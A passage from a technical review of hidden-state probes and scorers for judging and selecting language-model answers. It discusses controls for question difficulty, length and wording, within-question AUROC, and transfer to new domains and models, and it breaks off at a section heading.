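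SWIFT has the highest average on every dataset. On GSM8K and CoinFlip, Eurus-7B scores almost as high after further training, so most of SWIFT's lead over the unadapted models on these two datasets comes from training on the right kind of answers rather than from using hidden states. On the other four datasets, SWIFT stays ahead by 3 to 8 points. Eurus-7B might score higher with more extensive training, because Guo and colleagues used only small low-rank updates to save compute and trained on one correct and one incorrect answer per problem.

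The tests did not include a majority vote, which would have been easy to add because all six datasets have short answers that a program can compare. This omission matters for CoinFlip, where a single answer from Ministral 8B was right less than 30% of the time, although guessing yes or no would give 50%. Many outputs may therefore have had no usable answer. With 16 samples, SWIFT reached about 96%, but a majority vote that ignored unusable outputs might also have done well if avoiding them was the main task.

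Sampling more answers did not always improve accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, SWIFT's accuracy was 90.6% with four samples, 89.6% with 16 and 90.6% with 64. SWIFT's average accuracy over all datasets and generators rose with the number of samples and with the number of training questions, up to the full 6,000. LiLaVe's accuracy fell with more samples when it returned the highest-scoring answer, but not when it took a weighted vote. HSRM gained little from more samples.

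#### Which parts of SWIFT matter

The gate, which lets some tokens count more than others, raised the average on MATH from 54.8% to 57.5%. In nine worked examples, the largest positive and negative contributions came from digits, the word "boxed" and the marker that ends the model's turn. This fits the finding that the last tokens of an answer are the most informative.

Most of the layers could be removed with little loss in average accuracy. A version for Llama 3.1 8B that used only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32 averaged 74.5% on the three mathematics sets, compared with 74.6% for the version that used all layers, and had about an eighth of the parameters. The largest loss was on MATH with 64 samples, where accuracy fell from 62.6% to 60.0%.

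Guo and colleagues also trained SWIFT on logits, the raw scores for every possible next token, which are available for some commercial models whose hidden states are not. This version averaged 52.8% on MATH, 85.8% on GSM8K and 69.9% on AQuA-RAT. It scored 3 to 5 points lower than the version trained on hidden states but was about as good as the best of the six reward models, so much of the information SWIFT uses is still present in the logits.

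Text and hidden states may reveal different errors, so combining scores based on each can help. One rule ranks the answers by SWIFT and by a reward model, then chooses the answer whose worse rank is best. Given three answers with ranks of 1 and 5, 2 and 2, and 4 and 1, it chooses the second. The other rule rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 and averages them. Combining scores improved selection on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT but not noticeably on MATH, where SWIFT alone already performed far better than the reward models.

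### Cost and early selection

The methods differ in size by several orders of magnitude:

| Method | Input per answer | Training labels | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue | Change between two tokens, all layers | Final answer | None |
| Trajectory probe | 6,144 pooled and projected values | Final answer | About 6,000 |
| SWIFT | Every token, all layers | Final answer | 180,000 to 300,000 |
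| ReProbe | Attention and token probabilities | Steps judged by a language model | Under 10 million |
| TrajSelector | End of each step, last layer | Final answer, copied to every step | About 600 million |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate the resources needed to run a scorer. SWIFT uses far more hidden states than TrajSelector, but a program doesn't have to store them because it can compute SWIFT's gated average with running sums, as it can the mean and standard deviation.

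TrajSelector runs a small language model, but on one vector per step instead of one per token. Reasoning traces often had more than 512 steps and were limited to 10,000 tokens. Training was more demanding, using 133,700 solutions and eight data-centre GPUs. It is hard to tell from the results above whether the additional size is worthwhile, because no study compares TrajSelector with SWIFT or Clue on the same samples.

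All five methods can rank finished answers, but by then the system has already done most of the computation. *Tracing the Traces* avoids some of that computation by using its measures of how far and how directly the hidden states move during reasoning. Selection based on these measures used up to 70% fewer tokens than majority voting, with average accuracy at least as high. The 70% is the largest reduction and the accuracy is an average, so the test with the largest reduction may not have matched majority voting's accuracy.

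The signals often appeared early in the reasoning, so a system could drop unpromising attempts before they are complete. For example, generating eight attempts of 10,000 tokens each takes 80,000 tokens. Generating the first 1,000 tokens of all eight and then finishing only the most promising one takes 17,000, or 79% fewer.

Choosing which attempt to continue only works if an early score can distinguish between attempts at the same question. The early probe of He and colleagues could hardly do this, although it separated easy questions from hard ones fairly well. The measures in *Tracing the Traces* are different and may do better. But if they also mainly reflect question difficulty, they would be best used to decide how many samples a question needs, not which attempt to continue.

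## Tests that control for difficulty, length and wording

A score can predict whether an answer is correct without measuring the answer's quality. Hard questions produce more wrong answers, wrong answers are often longer, and some phrases appear more often in them. A probe can detect difficulty, length or wording from the hidden states.

### An easy task and a hard one

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example from real data. They study agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running tests. One agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once, the same rates as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard question. Suppose the score is again 0.9 for every attempt at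 the easy task and 0.1 for every attempt at the hard one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs:

| Success | Failure | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Success |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Failure |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |

With ties counted as half, the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within each task, every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.50 and choosing by score is the same as choosing at random. This succeeds 50% of the time on average across the two tasks, although each task has at least one successful attempt.

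Pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same question, and $A_{\text{within}}$ weights each question by its number of pairs. In the example, $w$ is 18%, but it shrinks quickly as questions are added. In one of the datasets used by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, $w$ is about 0.07%. If a probe improved from chance to perfect at comparing attempts at the same task, the pooled AUROC on that dataset would rise by only 0.0003. With one answer per question, $w$ is zero.

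Difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC when answers to different problems are pooled. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scored each of 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by the success rate of the other answers to the same problem. 92% of the problems had only one other answer. This score uses neither the question nor the answer being judged, yet its AUROC was 0.873. The same method reached 0.917 on 64 difficult science questions with 256 answers each from Llama 3.3 70B. A pooled AUROC of 0.85 or 0.9 therefore does not by itself show that a probe can recognise a good answer.

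Within a question, this baseline scores wrong answers higher than correct ones. If nine of ten answers are correct, each correct answer has eight correct ones among the other nine, while the wrong answer has nine, so the within-question AUROC is 0. A probe should still have to beat 0.5, the AUROC of a score that is the same for every answer to a question.

### Confidence and selection on factual questions

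*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* provides the most detailed comparison of the two uses. It tests two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten answers per question. The researchers trained a linear probe only on TriviaQA, using a single hidden state from the last token before the final answer. They compared the probe with the confidence, from 1 to 100, that the models state alongside their answers.

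The probe is far better calibrated than stated confidence. Its expected calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower across both models and all four sets. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the error was 0.015 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. The probe also had a higher pooled AUROC in every case.

Comparing answers to the same question gives different results. Except in the pooled column, the table covers only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. "Answer frequency" scores each answer by how many of the ten samples agree with it, which is the information majority voting uses.

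| Model and dataset | Mixed questions | Probe, pooled | Probe, within | Answer frequency, within | Stated confidence, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
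| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.585 |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.568 |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.521 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.487 |

Over all four sets, the probe's within-question AUROC is 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for Ministral, compared with 0.637 and 0.669 for answer frequency. The probe contains information about individual answers, but no more than a count of matching answers does.

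Using the probe to select answers gives the same result. With 32 answers per question, choosing the one with the highest probe score was right on 40.6% of questions for Qwen, averaged over the four sets, compared with 41.2% for majority voting. For Ministral, the figures were 35.7% and 36.2%. An oracle that picks a correct answer whenever there is one reached 56.7% for Qwen and 52.5% for Ministral, so both methods often missed a correct answer.

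The probe and the vote may make different mistakes even though they tie, so combining them could in principle beat either. The closest test of this used a version of Qwen3-14B trained to state the probe's scores. With 16 answers to each TriviaQA question, a vote weighted by this stated confidence was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a plain vote. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, so any gain is small.

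To train that version, the researchers replaced the confidence stated in each sampled answer with the probe's score and fine-tuned the base model on the edited text. On the three datasets not used for training, this cut Qwen's calibration error from 0.542 to 0.113, or to 0.099 when each answer got the average score for its question.

The probe is also an imperfect guide to which questions the model can answer. In a test on MMLU, the researchers presented each multiple-choice question with its options in four different orders. On questions where Qwen3-14B usually chose the same wrong answer in all four, the probe's average score was 0.67, although only 4% of the answers were correct. The probe is least helpful on these questions, where majority voting also fails.

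#### Questions that the model gets right half the time

Another way to control for difficulty is to keep only questions of similar difficulty. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* to test a rebuilt version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question from Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7b and kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, so recognising easy questions gives a classifier almost no advantage.

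Average accuracy was 56% to 59% for both models, depending on the layer. Guessing would give about 50%. With Llama's 16th layer, the same classifier had reached 83% on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences.

Some of that drop comes from wording rather than difficulty. The original false sentences often contained random substitutions, which can make them implausible. When Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false sentences to which the model assigned high probability, accuracy at the same layer fell to between 74% and 77%, depending on the training data. The further drop to 59% came after switching to free-form answers and restricting the test to half-right questions, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also uses only two older models and one hidden state per answer. It doesn't test selection among answers, where a classifier with 59% accuracy could still do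 slightly better than a random pick.

### Features of the question

A study with only one answer per question can still check whether the hidden states predict correctness better than simple facts about the question do.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* makes this comparison for models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, using the hidden state just before the first answer token. The first of four baselines uses word frequencies in the question, and the second uses numerical features of the question's text. The third adds the subject area, and the fourth also adds a label for the expected difficulty. The probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the best baseline.

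For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the baseline by 2.4 percentage points on the study's own 784 questions. It led by 3.0 points on questions about facts from before the model's training cutoff, but trailed by 2.5 points on the obscure questions in that group. Positive margins this small are weak evidence, because the probe's score is the best from 29 layers, while the baseline's is the best from only four sets of features.

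Llama 3.2 3B gave a very different result on two other datasets, with margins of about 25 points on PopQA, another factual dataset, and 21 on TriviaQA. Qwen3-1.7B's margin on PopQA was 4.4 points. Size doesn't explain the difference, since a larger Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached only 5.8. Llama's tendency to refuse doesn't explain it either, since about 83% of the margin remained when refusals were excluded.

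Even a margin of 25 points is no evidence that the probe can help choose an answer, because all candidates share this hidden state. Llama's hidden state may simply be a much better predictor of which facts the model has learned than the wording of the question is. Comparing a probe with question features rules out some simple explanations, but the hidden states may measure difficulty better than any baseline.

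*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports both kinds of control for its probe, which uses the prompt and the first 48 tokens of an answer, before the answer states a result. The paper tests Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters, on synthetic logic questions that ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

On a set of 1,164 questions, adding hidden states to token probabilities raised the pooled AUROC by 0.153. The gain was smaller when the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of deductions needed. This baseline reached 0.681, hidden states alone reached 0.683, and the two combined reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). The comparison is somewhat strict because one of the six facts was which option is correct, which a real system wouldn't know. It still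 shows that simple features of the question predict much of what the probe predicts.

### Early signals within a question

The same study also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the results. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and question features. In a larger analysis of 237 pairs, it did so 71% of the time.

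When each answer states its result explains much of the probe's accuracy. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer stated its result earlier than the correct one. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs but on only 52% of the remaining 52. It may therefore detect that the model is about to answer too soon, rather than a flaw in the logic. For finished answers, always choosing the one that states its result later would be right on 78% of the pairs, a higher share than the probe achieves.

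The visible words also contain the signal. A classifier based on word frequencies in the same 48 tokens was right on 75% of the 73 pairs and 76% of the 237. DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to classify the same text, matched the probe on the larger set. Hidden states may be more convenient to use because they are already computed during generation, but on these questions they showed no advantage over a text classifier.

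The within-question result was also limited to one model and one kind of task. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics, and 57% of 102 pairs on the logic questions with a related version of the model. Both intervals include chance.

#### A probe on the fourth token

Bulut tested an even earlier signal. A previous study had used a reasoning model's first four tokens to predict whether it would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut reconstructed that experiment using 128 competition problems with 256 solutions each, all by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849.

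On the 22 problems with enough failures to test, the same probe's within-question AUROC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed near chance at all ten positions tested, up to token 512. The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 by token 32, which fits He and colleagues' explanation that the question's influence on the hidden states fades as the answer grows.

A probe trained on many questions might miss a within-question signal because differences between questions dominate its training data. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training a new probe. The new probe's within-question AUROC was 0.490 at token 4, 0.556 at token 32 and 0.52 to 0.54 afterwards, so removing difficulty from the training data exposed only a weak signal.

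Three of the 22 problems were exceptions. Probes trained separately on each reached 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning first. Comparing solutions to the same problem rules out difficulty as an explanation, but not length. Bulut computed the hidden states with a compressed version of the model that wrote the solutions, which may have weakened the signal.

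#### Agent runs and length

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found similarly weak early signals in agents. They used recorded attempts by two models at 500 programming tasks, ten attempts per task. For each model, they trained linear probes on four layers after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. Only one combination of layer and turn was significantly better than chance, at 0.551.

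These tests are precise enough to exclude a strong signal but not a weak one. For the first model, 142 tasks had both successes and failures, which is enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a value of 0.53.

Their length baseline uses only the number of tokens so far, its logarithm, and the number of turns. For the first model, its pooled AUROC was 0.03 to 0.09 higher than that of the best hidden-state probe after one, three, five and ten turns. Its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, close to the chance level of 0.5. Probes could recover length from the hidden states almost perfectly, so a probe's high pooled score could come largely from length.

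Length can also affect a score through the choice of where to measure. Measuring a run when it is 25% complete requires knowing its final length. Esfandyaridoulabi et al. rebuilt a published failure monitor and found an AUROC of 0.630 at 25% completion, but 0.566 at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run. He et al. also take some of their measurements at a percentage of the finished answer. This is valid for ranking finished answers, but a system deciding whether to stop an unfinished answer can't use it.

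Signals within a task get stronger in later turns. In another set of runs, the score of a classifier based on the agent's visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The failures of weaker models were also easier to predict. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest.

Difficulty is still useful for deciding where to use computation. In a simulation based on recorded runs, one policy prioritized tasks that another model often solved and that used few tokens. With a budget of 2 million tokens, it solved about 167 of the 500 tasks, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn. The policy was given each task's average token use in advance, so a real system would probably gain less. Stopping unpromising runs early did not help, and the researchers estimate that it would need a within-task AUROC of roughly 0.84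 to 0.93 to do so.

### Why some selection tests succeed

Hidden states can still be useful for selecting answers. Yudin's trajectory probes and Clue both beat majority voting in some tests, and HSRM's within-question AUROC reached 0.724 on school mathematics. These methods mostly use more of the answer than the early probes do, so their scores draw on more information.

The results conflict most on TriviaQA, where both probes score complete attempts. Yudin's probe beat majority voting by 5.1 points with four answers from Llama 3.1 8B, while the probe for Qwen3-14B beat it by 0.7 points with 32 answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also reports near-ties with fewer answers, so the number of answers probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

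The task can't explain this contrast, because the dataset is the same. It probably matters elsewhere, since within-question AUROC for Qwen3-14B ranged from 0.561 to 0.743 across four factual datasets with a single probe. A mathematical solution also has more steps at which a mistake can show up in the hidden states. But no study described here compares within-question results for factual questions and mathematics using the same model and training method, so this explanation is untested.

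Training is a more promising candidate. The Qwen3-14B probe was trained on 9,987 answers to about 10,000 questions, so it had almost no examples of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Yudin's probe was trained on such pairs. However, when Li and Zhu and Guo and colleagues changed only the loss function, the results were mixed. Training directly on comparisons between attempts at the same task also helped little early in agent runs, with a within-task AUROC of 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. Pairwise training may help more with complete factual answers, but this is untested.

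The number of layers could matter as well. Yudin's features come from eight layers and every token of the answer, while the Qwen3-14B probe uses one layer at one token. Choosing a different single layer would not have helped much, because selection accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers. Nobody has tested joining layers on those answers, but in Li and Zhu's experiments on school mathematics, using four layers instead of one helped only slightly.

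The voting rule may account for some of the difference. Suppose four answers are "JFK", "John F. Kennedy", "Kennedy" and "Nixon", and the first three are correct. A vote that merges the three names is always right, while one that compares exact strings has a four-way tie and picks the wrong answer a quarter of the time. The Qwen3-14B study normalised the text of the answers before voting, but simple normalisation may not recognise "JFK" as Kennedy. A vote that leaves such names unmerged is easier to beat, and losing one question in 20 this way would account for Yudin's entire gain. Scoring the same answers with several merging rules would settle this, but that comparison has not been done.

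The models also differ in that Llama 3.1 8B is older and lacks the long reasoning of Qwen3-14B. The failures of weaker agents were easier to predict, and Llama 3.2 3B had a much larger correctness signal than the small Qwen models. These results come from other tasks and measures, so they only make a difference between models plausible.

A selector can also improve its score by avoiding unusable answers. In one test of the looped model, each question had four finished answers, and 39 questions had both correct and incorrect ones. The probe picked a correct answer for 34 of these 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only simple features, such as length and whether the answer had a final line, picked a correct answer for 35. For 34 of the 39 questions, at least one answer had no readable result.

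After the researcher resampled until every answer had a readable result, 32 mixed questions remained. The probe chose correctly on 27 and simple features on 24, while choosing at random would average 20.7. The probe's three-question lead over simple features is inconclusive with so few questions. The same shortcut could inflate scores on any selection test in which many answers hit a length limit.

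### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to find the right answer among several should report the following on questions kept out of training:

- Within-question AUROC, with the number of questions that have both correct and incorrect answers. The agent study needed 142 such tasks to detect an AUROC of 0.554, so a few dozen are enough only for much larger effects. The interval should come from resampling questions, not answers.
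- The same measure after shuffling the labels among the answers to each question. This keeps every question's success rate and breaks the link between an answer and its label, so the AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it doesn't, there is an error in the test.
- A baseline of simple features that differ between answers, including length, token probability, whether the answer hit the length limit, and whether it has a readable result. For reasoning tasks, it should also include when the result first appears.
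- A text classifier that gets exactly the same tokens as the probe. A word-frequency classifier is a cheap first check, but a claim that hidden states contain something the text doesn't reveal needs a strong fine-tuned model as well.
- Majority voting and oracle accuracy on the same samples. For names and free-form answers, the vote should merge equivalent strings, and the study should show how much the result depends on the merging rule.
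- A selector that combines all these cheap signals, with and without the probe. In the looped-model study, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that knew how far the finished answers agreed, along with their length, token probabilities and question features. That test concerned rejecting answers, and the equivalent test for selection would show whether the hidden states are worth extracting.

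## Tests on new domains and new models

A probe trained on one set of questions and one model may be unreliable when either changes. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests this for code. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten programs for each problem and judged each program with a single Yes or No. The predictors estimated whether a program passes its tests and whether the model's verdict on it is right. When a model rejects a faulty program, its verdict is right even though the program is wrong.

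The six predictors use four kinds of signal:

- Output confidence is the probability of the Yes or No token.
- EigenScore measures how closely the hidden states of several programs for the same problem agree.
- A linear probe uses the full hidden state at the point where the model gives its verdict. LAT uses the direction in which passing and failing solutions to the same problem differ most.
- Two causal methods, counterfactual simulation and the value probe, use only a small part of that hidden state, the part that controls the verdict.

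The causal methods come from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. The idea is that features a model actually uses should stay informative on new inputs, while features that merely correlate with success may not. Training looks for a six-dimensional subspace that can carry a verdict from one program, the source $s$, to another, the base $b$:

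$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

The six columns of $R$ are perpendicular and have length 1, so the formula swaps in the source's component within the subspace and leaves the rest of the base's hidden state unchanged. Training adjusts $R$ until the model outputs the source's verdict when run on the base. Counterfactual simulation then inserts a new program's component into 16 base programs and measures how consistently the model outputs the new program's verdict. The value probe is a logistic regression on the six numbers $R^{\top}h$.

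### Code in a new language or benchmark

The language test used the same set of competition problems in Python, C++ and Java, split into separate problems for training and testing. Each cell gives the AUROC in the training language, then in a new one.

| Method | Qwen3-Coder, verdict | Qwen3-Coder, program | gpt-oss, verdict | gpt-oss, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 → 0.643 | 0.759 → 0.755 | 0.542 → 0.536 | 0.696 → 0.691 |
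| Linear probe | 0.761 → 0.668 | 0.878 → 0.790 | 0.774 → 0.668 | 0.859 → 0.693 |
| LAT | – | 0.807 → 0.799 | – | 0.760 → 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 → 0.728 | 0.848 → 0.806 | 0.808 → 0.691 | 0.820 → 0.710 |
| Value probe | 0.758 → 0.728 | 0.861 → 0.810 | 0.713 → 0.646 | 0.846 → 0.666 |

Confidence barely changes, while the linear probe loses 0.09 to 0.17. For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, the value probe stays 0.04 ahead of the best non-causal method. Having fewer inputs doesn't explain this, because random six-dimensional subspaces reach only 0.48 to 0.61 in new languages, while the learned subspace reaches 0.70 to 0.75. But the causal methods have no significant advantage for gpt-oss or for program correctness with either model.

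In the benchmark test, predictors of program correctness transferred between LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries), scoring above chance in both directions, at 0.58 to 0.82. However, output confidence, which needs no labels, scored higher for Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, reaching 0.815 compared with 0.697 for the linear probe trained on BigCodeBench.

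Verdict predictors did worse. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC of all the trained ones fell to between 0.45 and 0.49 when they were moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. One possible reason is that they learned little more than to trust a Yes, as the linear probe for gpt-oss may have done. On LiveCodeBench, 80% of gpt-oss's programs passed, but it accepted only 45%. With its balanced accuracy of 62.8%, this implies that about 89% of its Yes verdicts were right, but only 27% of its No verdicts. On BigCodeBench, the shares were about 59% and 64%. A classifier that treated every Yes as right and every No as wrong would have an AUROC of about 0.81 on LiveCodeBench and 0.47 on BigCodeBench. The linear probe's figures were 0.829 and 0.478.

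EigenScore requires no training, so it can't lose performance to a shift between training and test data, but it was often near chance anyway. Its AUROC was 0.504 for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder would solve a LiveCodeBench problem in at least half of its attempts, compared with 0.877 for average confidence.

None of the methods was very good at choosing among programs for the same problem. In a new language, the within-problem AUROC for program correctness was 0.58 to 0.64 for both models. Campos and colleagues also trained a probe on the last prompt token, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-Coder, this probe's pooled AUROC was 0.891, slightly above the 0.886 of the probe on the finished program. For gpt-oss, the prompt probe did much worse than the finished-program probe (0.720 against 0.851), so gpt-oss's hidden states evidently contain more information about the individual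 program than Qwen3-Coder's do.

#### Prompt length

Di Cicco found almost the same figure with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. On 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, a probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, and a classifier that used only the number of prompt tokens $n$ reached 0.657. To remove this effect, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to each dimension $j$ of the hidden state and subtracted it:

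$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (a_j + b_j n)$$

The probe still reached 0.842, so prompt length explains only a small part of its performance. The subtraction removes only linear effects, although more flexible models of length predicted success no better than the simple one. It also does not remove other signs of difficulty, such as the type of algorithm a task needs.

All training and test tasks came from the same benchmark, so the study can't show whether the probe transfers. The Qwen3-Coder experiment gives some reason for caution, because the prompt probe's score fell from 0.891 to 0.755 in a new programming language. The reported interval of ±0.008 around 0.881 covers only variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. A standard formula for the uncertainty from sampling that many tasks gives about ±0.035.

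### From trivia to other subjects

In *No Answer Needed*, Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) also used the hidden state before the answer, with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they separately averaged the states for TriviaQA questions it answered correctly and incorrectly, and used the difference between the two averages as a scoring direction. They compared this direction with a classifier trained on question embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. They fitted both using only TriviaQA. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

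| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Question text |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The text classifier is slightly better on TriviaQA but worse on nearly everything else. It probably learned which trivia topics a model finds hard, which doesn't help with birth years. The hidden states must contain something more general about what the model knows. Finding it takes little data, since the direction from 2,560 questions was about as good as the one from all 48,540.

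The direction fails on GSM8K but works for sums like 5 plus 2, so numbers alone don't explain the failure. A direction trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of cases correctly, with right and wrong answers apparently weighted equally. The hidden states therefore carry a signal for multi-step problems, but it must lie mostly in another direction. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K questions and probably answered without writing out their working. A probe on complete solutions might transfer differently. HSRM, for example, scored complete solutions and transferred from school mathematics to OlympiadBench, though this transfer stayed within mathematics.

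Transfer between factual datasets also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained a probe on each of three datasets and tested it without changes on the other two. On their own datasets, the probes for Llama 3.2 3B scored an average of 18.9 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the more common label. On the other datasets, they scored 15.2 points above it. Gemma's probes beat the baseline on their own datasets but fell below it on the others, where Qwen's probes also lost their small lead.

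### New wording and formats

A probe can fail even when the subject stays the same. Huang and colleagues changed the presentation of five tasks for Llama 3 8B without changing what the model had to do. A linear probe on the last prompt token did worse after each of the ten changes. Its AUROC fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when a price question used a different currency format, and from 0.822 to 0.444 when sentences about who received an object used new templates. Replacing the option letters in MMLU lowered it only slightly, from 0.804 to 0.784.

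On the original tasks, the probe's average AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for output confidence. After the changes, the probe lost this advantage, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.72 for output confidence. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases. The test was strict because Huang and colleagues deliberately picked changes that made the model less accurate.

Transfer between tasks can also work in one direction only. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested probes for the model's verification of its own answers. A probe trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, but a probe trained on TriviaQA had an AUROC of only 0.587 on MNLI.

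Less is known about transfer between sampling settings. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports better detection at higher temperatures, but it uses separate probes trained at each temperature, so it does not test transfer. The LiLaVe experiments tested transfer between temperatures, and the results depended on the dataset, so training on a mixture of temperatures is a sensible precaution.

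### Does displacement transfer better?

Damirchi and colleagues argue that single-layer probes transfer poorly because they tend to learn surface wording. Subtracting each layer's hidden state from the next layer's should remove what stays constant between them and leave what reflects the model's processing.

Truth as a Trajectory computes these differences for every token and layer. An LSTM, a small network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running memory, then scores the sequence. Each training and test question has several possible continuations, only one of them correct, so recognising easy questions doesn't help. The model doesn't write these continuations itself, so the test measures how well the method recognises a correct option rather than how well it predicts the model's own success.

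Damirchi and colleagues compared the LSTM with a linear probe on the last token at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, training each on one dataset and testing it on eight others. The LSTM transferred better on average from all eight training datasets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points. However, the two methods differ in the number of layers and tokens they use and in the type of classifier, as well as in the subtraction. Giving the same LSTM the raw hidden states isolates the effect of the subtraction. The table shows average accuracy on the other datasets, in percent.

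| Training set | Linear probe | LSTM, raw states | LSTM, displacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.5 | 83.6 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science with a given fact) | 65.1 | 69.9 | 76.8 |

Raw states do better in one case, displacements do better in another, and the third is close to a tie. Raw states average 76.7% and displacements 77.5%, so most of the gain over the linear probe comes from other parts of the method. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that raw states did badly after training on OpenBookQA because its prompts include a statement of fact, whose wording the LSTM could overfit. This explanation is possible but rests on one dataset. On toxic language, where wording matters more directly, displacements beat raw states on unfamiliar data for three of four models, by at most 2.2 points, and were 1.2 points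 worse for the fourth.

Subtracting one layer's hidden state from another's need not remove the effect of wording, because the update a layer makes also depends on the words. A linear probe on the joined hidden states of several layers can already use such differences, though computing them in advance may make training easier.

The evidence for using many layers is stronger. When the LSTM was trained on ARC-Challenge, restricting it to the middle layer reduced its accuracy on the other datasets from 79.3% to 70.4%, about the same as the linear probe. Restricting it to the last token but keeping all layers gave 73.7%. A network that ignored the order of the differences scored 4 to 6 points lower than the LSTM, depending on the training set. The linear probe did worse than the LSTM even when its best layer was picked in hindsight, so the choice of layer doesn't explain its lower accuracy.

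On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9%, while the one trained on BoolQ scored 85.1%. A classifier should rarely do so much better on an unfamiliar task than one trained for it, so this result needs an explanation before anyone relies on the exact figures.

### When the ranking transfers but the threshold fails

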